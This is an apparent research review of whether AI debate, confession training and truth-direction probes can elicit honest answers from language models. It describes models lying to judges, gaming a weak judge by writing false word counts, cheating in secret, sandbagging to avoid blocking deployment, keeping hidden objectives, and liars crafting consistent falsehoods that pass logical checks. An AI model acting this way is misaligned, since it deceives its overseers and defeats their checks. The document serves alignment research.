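Coherence may be a sign of a good debater, since the more coherent of the 15 models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). But this correlation is across different models, whereas in self-play both debaters are the same model, and one of them has a reason to lie.

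Coherence is also easy to achieve without knowing anything. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes their tests for negation and rewording. They also tried to make a model more coherent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit. This improved its results on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A debate judge who rewarded consistency might get much the same result, or might teach debaters to settle on a story early.

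The judge would like to know whether the debater is calibrated, meaning that claims it calls 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Older evidence suggests that training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

### Admitting ignorance

An honest debater who is unsure could also say "I don't know". Models often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they do so because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined used this scoring.

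They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and making wrong answers cost points. With a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 90% the cost is 9 points, so a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. Alice, at 60%, would expect to lose 3 points by answering and should say that she doesn't know.

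The answer "I don't know" is harder to use in a debate, partly because debate is zero-sum. If it ends the exchange in a draw, any debater who expects to lose more often than win will give it. A liar could also use it to avoid an awkward question. A debater who gives this answer should therefore have to justify it, for instance by naming the measurement that would settle the question. The opponent could then dispute the justification like any other claim.

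Requiring debaters to explain their uncertainty deals with lazy evasion, but an honest debater can't always do so convincingly. Its doubt may come from having seen many similar cases, which it can't easily show to a judge. A liar with an obfuscated argument can truthfully say it doesn't know and explain exactly why the question is hard. The judge would have no grounds for accepting the honest debater's explanation and rejecting the liar's.

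Some questions have no definite answer for a debater to know. A commenter on the 2019 writeup gives the example of whether viruses are alive, where the sensible reply is that "alive" is too vague. Letting debaters agree that a question is too vague would be more honest than forcing them to choose an answer, but it could produce many uninformative ties.

### Human witnesses

Psychologists have also found that consistency and honesty don't always go together in people, but many police officers take inconsistency as a sign of lying. *The devil is in the detail*, by Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, cites a survey in which 82% of officers believed that a truthful person's successive statements are more consistent than a liar's.

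The main reason to doubt that honest people are more consistent than liars is the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. It holds that liars try to remember and repeat what they said last time because they know they need to be consistent. Truth-tellers think back to the event, and each time they may remember something new or leave something out. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, adds that liars like to keep their stories simple, partly because they may expect further interviews.

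Hudson and colleagues tested this with 160 people, who chose whether to lie. The truth-tellers watched a short nature documentary, while the liars took a USB stick from an empty room and later lied about what they had done. Everyone gave two accounts with a short break in between. The two groups repeated and omitted about the same number of details, but the truth-tellers added more new details the second time. This made the liars' accounts slightly more consistent overall.

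The closest parallel to questioning separate copies is a study by Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson, who interrogated the members of ten truthful pairs and ten lying pairs about an alibi. Members of lying pairs agreed with each other more than members of truthful pairs did. The study was small, but we would expect this result if liars can settle on a story beforehand, as a debater's copies can when they all inherit the same note.

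Other experiments have found the opposite. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, argued that earlier studies had made repetition easy for liars, who could predict the questions and often knew that another interview was coming. They had 24 guilty and 24 innocent people claim to have carried out the same innocent tasks. They demanded quick answers to questions about specific details, such as the color of an office door, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. The innocent people gave the same answer both times to 89% of the questions, and the guilty people to 71%. But classifying people by consistency alone was correct only 69% of the time.

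*The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory for the truth* (Dianiska and Meissner, 2023) also found that true accounts were more consistent than false ones after a week. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines results from 52 studies, reports some evidence that liars are less consistent within a single statement. So the human evidence shows that either honest people or liars can be more consistent, depending on how well the liar can prepare and what the interviewer asks.

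The kind of inconsistency matters too. Dianiska and Meissner describe an experiment in which details that witnesses mentioned only in their first account were 93% accurate, details they mentioned only in their second were 87% accurate, and details on which they contradicted themselves were only 49% accurate. Direct contradictions were rare, however, and most of the honest inconsistency in these studies consists of additions and omissions. Alice's copies contradict each other outright when Bob makes them say yes or no. The human studies therefore support her only in part, because the honest accounts in them changed but seldom reversed.

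They also involve truth-tellers who were present at the event. Masip and colleagues found that the guilty gave evasive answers, including "I don't know", to 28% of questions, compared with 6% for the innocent, and that this difference identified 87.5% of people correctly. An innocent person who has just walked through an office door can usually say what color it was. An honest debater discussing an unsolved scientific question may have to say "I don't know" much more often, and a judge who had learned to distrust evasive witnesses would distrust that debater too.

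## Whether honest reporting is the simplest policy to learn

Training might tend to produce honest debaters even if judges can't tell them from liars. The reward alone gives no reason to expect this, since modelling the judge earns at least as much as honest reporting. But when two policies earn nearly the same reward, which one a model learns depends on other features of training. Researchers often expect the model to learn the simpler one, and saying what you know seems simpler than working out what someone else wants to hear.

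### Three meanings of "simple"

People who call a policy simple may mean that it is

- *short to describe*, so a few bits of information are enough to specify it,
- *cheap to compute*, so it takes few steps to answer a question, or
- *close to the pretrained model*, so training has to change little to reach it. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.)

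The policy with the shortest description, the one that takes the least computation and the one closest to what the pretrained model already does can all be different. Suppose a model has to learn to say whether a number below a million is prime. The rule "try every possible divisor" is short, but can take nearly a thousand divisions. A stored list of all 78,498 primes in that range is much longer, but searching it takes only about 17 comparisons. If the pretrained model already tends to call any number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 prime, that habit is the closest policy, although it is often wrong.

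Theoretical work on honesty has mostly used the first two meanings, which are easier to reason about. In practice, training starts from a pretrained model and adjusts its weights in small steps, so the third meaning is probably the most relevant to real AI debaters.

### Reporting the world or predicting the human

Christiano described the two policies in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagined training an AI to make money for him and to answer questions about what is going on, such as why someone has just wired him $1,000. People can reliably answer the training questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, he would like it to say so when he asks.

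A model could do well on the training questions either by honest reporting, which means answering according to what it believes, or by predicting how a person would answer. The second policy becomes judge-modelling when that person is the judge. The two policies give different answers only on questions that people get wrong or can't answer, which are the questions people most need an AI for.

After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected models to learn some form of honest reporting. The intuition is that honest reporting doesn't require a model of the human. He gave two reasons to doubt this. First, people make predictable mistakes, and only a policy that predicts people can reproduce those mistakes. Second, a model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability, but it may have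 to learn from scratch how to put its own thoughts into words.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. The AI has to know about the screen to predict the video correctly, so an honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates a person watching the video says that the diamond is safe. If the training examples include only thefts that people can see, the two reporters always agree in training.

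In a debate, an opponent who knows about the screen can mention it, so the two policies differ only where a false answer would survive the opponent's objections.

### Adding up the parts

Evan Hubinger compared the policies more exactly in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). Both need a model of the world and a way to work out what follows from it, and they differ only in the last step. The honest policy translates its conclusions into ordinary language. The other policy looks through its conclusions for one about how a human would answer the question, and gives that answer. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without understanding it.

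A toy sum shows what the comparison depends on. The sizes are made up.

| Part | What it does | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| W | Models the world, apart from the judge | 1,000 |
| D | Works out what follows | 50 |
| T | Translates conclusions into human language | 40 |
| J | Predicts what the judge will accept | 100 |
| F | Rules out statements the model believes false | 5 |

| Situation | Honest reporting | Judge-modelling |
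|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, with no other use for J | W + D + T = 1,090 | W + D + J = 1,150 |
| Answering questions, when the model needs J anyway | W + D + J + T = 1,190 | W + D + J = 1,150 |
| Debating | W + D + J + T + F = 1,195 | W + D + J + T = 1,190 |

The first row matches the intuition that honesty is simpler, because honest reporting doesn't require modelling the judge. In the second row, the model already predicts people as part of its other work, as language models do, so leaving out J no longer makes honest reporting simpler. Honest reporting is then the more complex policy because it requires the translation.

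The honest debater also has to win, so it needs J as well, to choose true statements that this judge will understand and believe. The judge-modelling debater probably needs T, because it has to foresee which true objections its opponent could put into words. If so, the two policies share all their large parts. The honest policy has an extra rule, which limits it to the most convincing statement that it believes.

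In a common idealization of learning, each extra bit needed to specify a policy halves its initial probability. If honest reporting needed five more bits than judge-modelling, judge-modelling would be 2⁵ = 32 times as likely before training rewards either one. But nobody knows the real size of F. It could be close to zero if the model already marks which statements it believes, for instance with a truth direction, which is a direction in its internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. So in a debate, honest reporting loses its large advantage, and the small remaining difference could favour either policy.

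The complexity of T is also uncertain. Hubinger pointed out that a world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about language, which the honest policy could reuse. He thought this might well close the gap in complexity, but gave two cases in which it would not. If the model predicts people by simulating their neurons, it may not contain a dictionary that is easy to extract. If it has a more abstract model of human reasoning, that model has to include human mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse it may be to copy those too. The resulting policy would be no more truthful than one that predicts human answers.

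### Translating unfamiliar concepts

T may also grow as models become more capable. Christiano and colleagues describe a model that keeps track of what is at every point in space. Translating this into "the diamond is in the vault" is easy, because the reporter can search the points inside the vault for a diamond. If the model represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields, each further level of description makes the translation longer. J depends only on the person, so it stays the same. In the first row of the toy sum, honest reporting stops being the shorter policy once T exceeds 100 bits.

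They thought a model that reasons about everything in terms of fundamental physics was unlikely. They worried more about messy concepts that match nothing a person would recognize, and saw hints of these in the language models of the time. But they also thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to identify. This is fairly plausible for everyday subjects, because language models learn from human writing. It is less plausible for subjects where a model has worked out things that no person has written about, which are where judges most need help.

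### Which policy is faster

Honest reporting looks simpler if simplicity is measured by how little computation a policy needs. Simulating a person's reasoning takes computation even for a single question, while an honest reporter may only have to look up something the model has already worked out. Developers could try to favor honest reporting by penalizing reporters for the computation they use.

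However, looking up an answer in the model's picture of the world can be slow. If that picture has 10¹³ variables, the answer to an ordinary question may depend on many of them, and simulating a person who decides quickly could take less time.

A model can also work out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, a reporter that simulates the viewer can answer "safe" without working out whether the theft takes place, which an honest reporter would have to do.

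Something similar could happen in a debate if the judge has a known weakness. If the judge always believes confident answers with many figures, a debater can exploit that without working out which answer is right. But it still has to predict the opponent's replies, and against a strong opponent that may take more computation than finding the truth. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation than about penalizing length. They couldn't rule out that a hard enough set of training questions would make honest reporting the faster policy.

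### Penalizing inconsistent answers

Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. For example, people could show it two nearly identical robberies where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it is probably simulating a viewer.

*ELK prize results* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's report on a public contest on the problem, gives a neater version. A thief puts up the false screen in one second, then halves the time with each new attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer can no longer see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are otherwise almost identical, and an honest reporter gives much the same answer about both. A reporter that simulates the viewer answers "stolen" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth.

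Like cross-examination, this method compares answers that the model gives separately. If people choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other answers each of its answers must be consistent with. It might have to take an enormous number of them into account, in which case answering honestly could require the least computation.

The counterexample is that a simulated human can be consistent too. Instead of predicting what a viewer would say about each video, the reporter can look for a story that would pass every check people know how to make. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, some consistent false story probably exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Second, the work of finding it depends mainly on how people think rather than on how complex the AI's own picture of the world is, so for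 a sufficiently complicated AI it would be less work than translating. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest reporting a large advantage.

The contest produced 197 proposals, and the Center gave counterexamples to all the main types. The test with the screen fails if similar situations don't look similar inside the model. For example, if a model stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. Another proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could encode the information the second AI needs in false answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

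The researchers wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, so they rejected a proposal if there was one conceivable way it could fail. These counterexamples therefore show that no known penalty guarantees honest reporting, but not that training a real model would usually produce the simulator. Christiano gave about even odds that a solution for the worst case exists.

### Mistakes the judge makes predictably

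Honest reporting and judge-modelling fit the training data equally well when the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, judge-modelling fits better because it can learn to predict them. Random mistakes don't favor either policy, since neither can predict them.

A few systematic mistakes can outweigh a large advantage in simplicity. Suppose each policy has to predict the judge's verdicts and allows a 1% chance that any prediction is wrong. When the judge makes a mistake that judge-modelling expected, judge-modelling gave that verdict a probability of 99% and honest reporting gave it 1%. The ratio is 99 to 1, which is worth

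log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits

in favor of judge-modelling. In the first row of the toy sum, honest reporting was 60 bits shorter. Ten such mistakes would more than cancel that, and a training run can easily contain thousands of verdicts.

Debate training rewards winning, not predicting verdicts, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly. But the effect is in the same direction, because the judge's predictable mistakes still reduce an honest debater's reward.

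Developers could train only on questions that the judge gets right, and hope that the model stays honest on harder ones. This removes the pressure toward judge-modelling, but the two policies again do equally well in training, so it doesn't favor honesty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind and methods that use no human labels in three realistic situations that make the task harder. No method worked reliably in all three.

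### Starting from a pretrained model

The toy sum assumes that training has to build a policy from nothing. But a debater that starts as a language model already has a world model, a command of language, and some ability to predict people, so training only has to determine how it uses them.

Either policy could be closer to what the model already does. Pretraining teaches the model to predict what people write, so it has had far more practice predicting what someone would say than describing its own beliefs. But developers usually then train it as an assistant and reward it for truthful answers in many conversations. If honest answering is already a strong habit, a moderate number of mistaken verdicts may not break it.

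Some experiments suggest that a model's starting point strongly affects whether it learns to be honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that keeping the model closer to its original, honest version during training cut the rate of deceptive answers from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%.

The order in which training introduces rewards can also matter. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulated training in which a model could do a task, cheat openly, cheat in secret, or report a problem with the task. When the reward for reporting was in place before the penalty for cheating, 98 of 100 runs ended in reporting. In one setting where it wasn't, 50 of 100 runs were still cheating in secret after 8,000 updates. So it may help to start rewarding honesty before the model has learned to conceal things.

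It is less clear that models have a general habit of honesty or dishonesty that training could strengthen. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (2026) reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same effects on their other behavior as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew made them only slightly more dishonest about unrelated things. This is mildly reassuring about debate, where one side often has to argue for a falsehood, but honesty learned in one setting may not spread far either.

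Nor does honesty seem to come automatically with a better picture of the world, judging by the larger models that Ren and colleagues tested.

### Training models to admit mistakes

Researchers have also tried to train honest reporting directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks a school-level factual question and the model gives either a right or a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model answers honestly. The training covered both of the model's replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

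The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one, they told it to book flights for visitors to a conference, but also to use only American Airlines, even though this was much more expensive, and to keep that restriction confidential. Afterward, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and rarely claimed to have a hidden objective when it had none. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error, the fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

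So a habit of admitting wrong answers about school subjects carried over to a very different kind of secret. Two further experiments help explain why.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, and most of the effect disappeared. The original model could already report whether such answers were true, so this training had little dishonesty to correct. The full training had more to correct, because training a model only to give the wrong answers lowered the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

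The other experiment used very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call these answers false mostly eliminated the wider honesty, while training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of it. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn honest reporting as a distinct policy, because the wider honesty depended on training the model to say what it believed rather than what was correct.

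The results have limits that matter for debate. The model got its secret objective from written instructions, and nothing rewarded it for keeping the secret, whereas debate training would reward successful lies. The fine-tuned model also obeyed its developer's instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%), so it may have confessed partly because it had become worse at following the instruction to keep quiet. It still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before.

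Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to answer honestly about its own deceptive behavior, then tested it in five settings unlike the training data. Its average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. In three of the settings, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about a specific subject, and it lied less about that subject after honesty training on unrelated subjects.

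They also tried to make the model always honest in a specially marked part of its reply, even if it lied elsewhere. This did no better than training the model to be more honest in general. When they trained it to lie in its ordinary replies, it told the same lies in the marked part.

Tests on models trained to lie need careful interpretation. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), examined seven families of such models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. If such a model starts to give the correct answer after honesty training, it may have changed its belief or dropped a learned phrase rather than stopped lying.

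In *Split Personality Training* (2026), Dietz trained a small set of extra weights to give a model an "honest persona". The system switches these weights on only after the main model has finished its answer. The persona detected cheating with 96% accuracy in a model that other researchers had trained to hide it. This suggests that honest reporting can be a fairly small addition to a model that already contains information about what it did, although the addition still needs training on the right examples.

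### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's work on confessions, which began with a paper in December 2025, relies explicitly on the idea that telling the truth is easier than lying. After answering a request, a model is prompted to write a confession, a report on whether it followed each instruction and what it was unsure about. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't change the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

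Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is then the "path of least resistance", even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing with a trick, so the trick earns more on average. If a false confession would also fool the judge 50% of the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more often than that. An honest confession should be easy to get accepted, because the model can show the judge how the trick worked, and checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching the whole answer for faults.

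One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting wrong counts as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its wrong counts.

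This is evidence for the idea, because the same judge failed on the answers but was good enough for the confessions. It is less clear how much the training improved honesty in general. In OpenAI's other tests, the model already confessed fairly well before training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its errors. Training made it more likely to state clearly that it had broken an instruction, but this could be because it became more thorough. In a test of whether the model deliberately did badly, its confessions seemed to get worse with training. It often admitted giving wrong answers, but did not say that it gave them to stay below a score that would have stopped the company from deploying it.

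A confession is also easy to check only when it admits something. If the model says that it did nothing wrong, the judge has to examine the whole answer, which confessions were supposed to make unnecessary. One critic gave an example in which this makes silence the better policy. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If it says nothing, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If it confesses, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation and marks it as wrong. With a reward of 1 for a confession that the judge accepts and 0 otherwise, silence earns 0.999 on average and honesty earns 0.95. For honesty to earn more on average, the penalty for a concealed fault would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward, since 0.999 − 0.001 × 49 = 0.95. OpenAI's researchers have said they are working on a heavy penalty for omissions and on giving the judge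 more computing power than the model.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden goal still gave a specific and sinister account of one when asked. A model might also confess honestly only because it has worked out that the grader favors honesty at that moment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises this possibility about models trained to seek reward.

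The argument for confessions doesn't apply directly to debate. Confessing is easy because it doesn't reduce the model's reward, whereas a debater who admits that its answer is wrong will usually lose. Developers could ask each debater for a separate confession after the verdict and reward it without changing the result of the debate. That might work for faults that show up in the transcript, such as a false quotation or a changed definition. It would work less well for whether the debater believed its own answer, because a judge can't look that up.

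## Whether models represent truth in one way, and whom that helps

A debater needs little added to its policy to say only what it believes if the model already represents which statements it takes to be true. Researchers have found such representations in many language models, but they disagree about whether a model represents truth in one way or differently for each kind of question. In either case, a dishonest debater could also use these representations.

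### Finding a truth direction

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A truth direction is one along which true statements score high and false statements score low.

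Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found such directions by subtracting averages. If μ⁺ is the model's average activation on true statements and μ⁻ its average on false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Suppose each statement has only two activations, which average (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 2) for false ones. Then θ = (2, −1). To classify a new statement with activations (3.8, 1.2), the probe subtracts the midpoint of the two averages, (3, 1.5), which leaves (0.8, −0.3). The score is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.9, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

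Marks and Tegmark used simple statements about which city is in which country, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on the number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. So the probes had detected something common to both kinds of statement.

Probes that separate true statements from false ones don't seem to be detecting only how likely the text is, even though true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, the probes did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sets of statements like this one.

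They also added θ to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations while it was reading false statements, and its verdicts moved 85% of the way toward those it gave for true statements. Subtracting θ while it was reading true statements moved the verdicts 97% of the way in the other direction.

All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish truth from common belief. This matters in debate because a direction that represents common belief would be more useful for predicting the judge than for reporting honestly.

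### Statements containing "not"

Early probes often failed on negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions. True statements score high along the general direction whether they are affirmative or negated, but along the polarity-sensitive direction they score high if affirmative and low if negated.

In this example with made-up numbers, the polarity-sensitive signal is twice as strong as the general one:

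| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score from a probe trained on affirmative statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is in Germany (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Berlin is in France (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Berlin is not in France (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Berlin is not in Germany (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives a direction proportional to (1, 2), which misclassifies both negated statements. This can be fixed by finding one direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, then adding them. Here (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), so the polarity-sensitive part cancels.

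*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports the same reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper measures it with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the problem disappeared. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

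### Why models would track truth

Pretraining doesn't teach language models to label statements as true or false, so it is not obvious why they should have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that a truth direction helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

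In a collection of news articles with labeled events, about 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions in the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. They were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a very small model and trained it on sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random. A model that knows whether the first fact is correct can predict the second one better. If a share ρ of the sequences is correct and there are very many possible answers, this knowledge saves

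−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. That is a full bit when half the sequences are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The model first memorized the facts, and only later developed a direction that separated correct sequences from random ones. It did so by comparing the answer it remembered with the one in the text. When they matched, they partly canceled out, and the model became more confident about its next prediction.

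If large models also learn to track truth this way, the feature is useful in pretraining partly because it helps them predict when more falsehoods will follow. It did not develop as an aid to honesty. In this toy setting, "true" also means only "frequent in the training data", which is closer to common belief than to fact.

### One direction or several

Later experiments with more varied questions had mixed results. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others of the same kind, but biology and mathematics each needed their own probe. A probe trained on six of the sets together did not work well on the seventh.

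"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for what they measured. They treated directions as nearly orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them was below 0.5, which includes angles only slightly above 60 degrees. The cosine can also mislead, because most of the numbers in an activation hardly vary. Suppose two numbers have variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. But the probes nearly always agree, because the second number barely affects the score.

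*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The corrected similarity almost perfectly predicted how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity).

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the other four. They failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on lies told to agree with a user. In these cases, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer after a user claiming to be an expert gave a different one.

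Sycophancy matters for debate because a debater who tells the judge what the judge wants to hear is doing something similar. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that truthfulness and resistance to pressure from a user are largely separate inside a model. Pushing Gemma 3's activations along its truthful direction made the model more accurate but no less likely to give in to the user.

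When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions coexist with specialized ones, and that training on a single kind of example often fails to find the general ones. This is plausible, but as they note, the probe could instead be combining several features. If one feature tracks factual truth and another tracks whether the model is flattering the user, their sum could work for both. When Ying and colleagues added specialized directions to a model's activations, the model usually favored correct answers slightly more. Adding the general direction made it favor them slightly less, so the model may not use that direction to answer questions.

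Truth directions also weaken as questions get harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, and even a probe trained on the longer lists scored only 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and could not write out their reasoning, so larger models may do better, but debate is meant for questions that take far more steps.

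### Consistent answers without truth

The probes so far all needed examples that people had labeled as true or false, but there are no labels for questions whose answers nobody knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding truth by its logical structure instead. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

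For each yes-or-no question, the method writes one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that the two versions are true, and training minimizes the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always giving 0.5, which would make the first term zero but result in a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has no loss.

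Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrong answers at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Suppose *h* is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If the probe answers *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the first term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. A probe that detects mentions of animals therefore has the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

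The proof doesn't establish which feature a real probe will find, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes then learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another test, they included in the prompt what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. A debater's activations presumably also contain the judge's likely opinion, so a probe of this kind could detect that opinion instead of the truth.

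### Reading truth backward

Suppose a debater does have a single, reliable truth direction, and the question is whether some statement is true. The two policies are then

- honest debater: say "true" if θ·*x* is positive and "false" if it is negative;
- liar: say "false" if θ·*x* is positive and "true" if it is negative.

In a model with 4,096 activations, the honest and lying policies each need 4,096 multiplications to find the score, and the liar then changes one sign. The truth feature therefore lets both policies answer with little computation. At best, it removes the small amount of extra work the honest debater must do to say only what it believes, without giving honesty an advantage.

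Contrast-consistent search has the same symmetry. If a probe's two probabilities always add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction represents truth. Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave better accuracy, but suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the true end.

Their suggestion also shows why a liar can't deny everything. Consider these statements:

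| Statement | Truth | Everything reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is in Germany | true | false |
| Berlin is in Spain | false | true |
| Berlin is in Germany and in Spain | false | true |

The last column contradicts itself, because the third statement can't be true if the first is false. A liar therefore has to reverse some answers and leave others alone. Only the liar has to do this extra work, but it is often a small amount. If the liar chooses well which answers to reverse, its answers describe a possible world, so they pass every logical test, including those that use "and".

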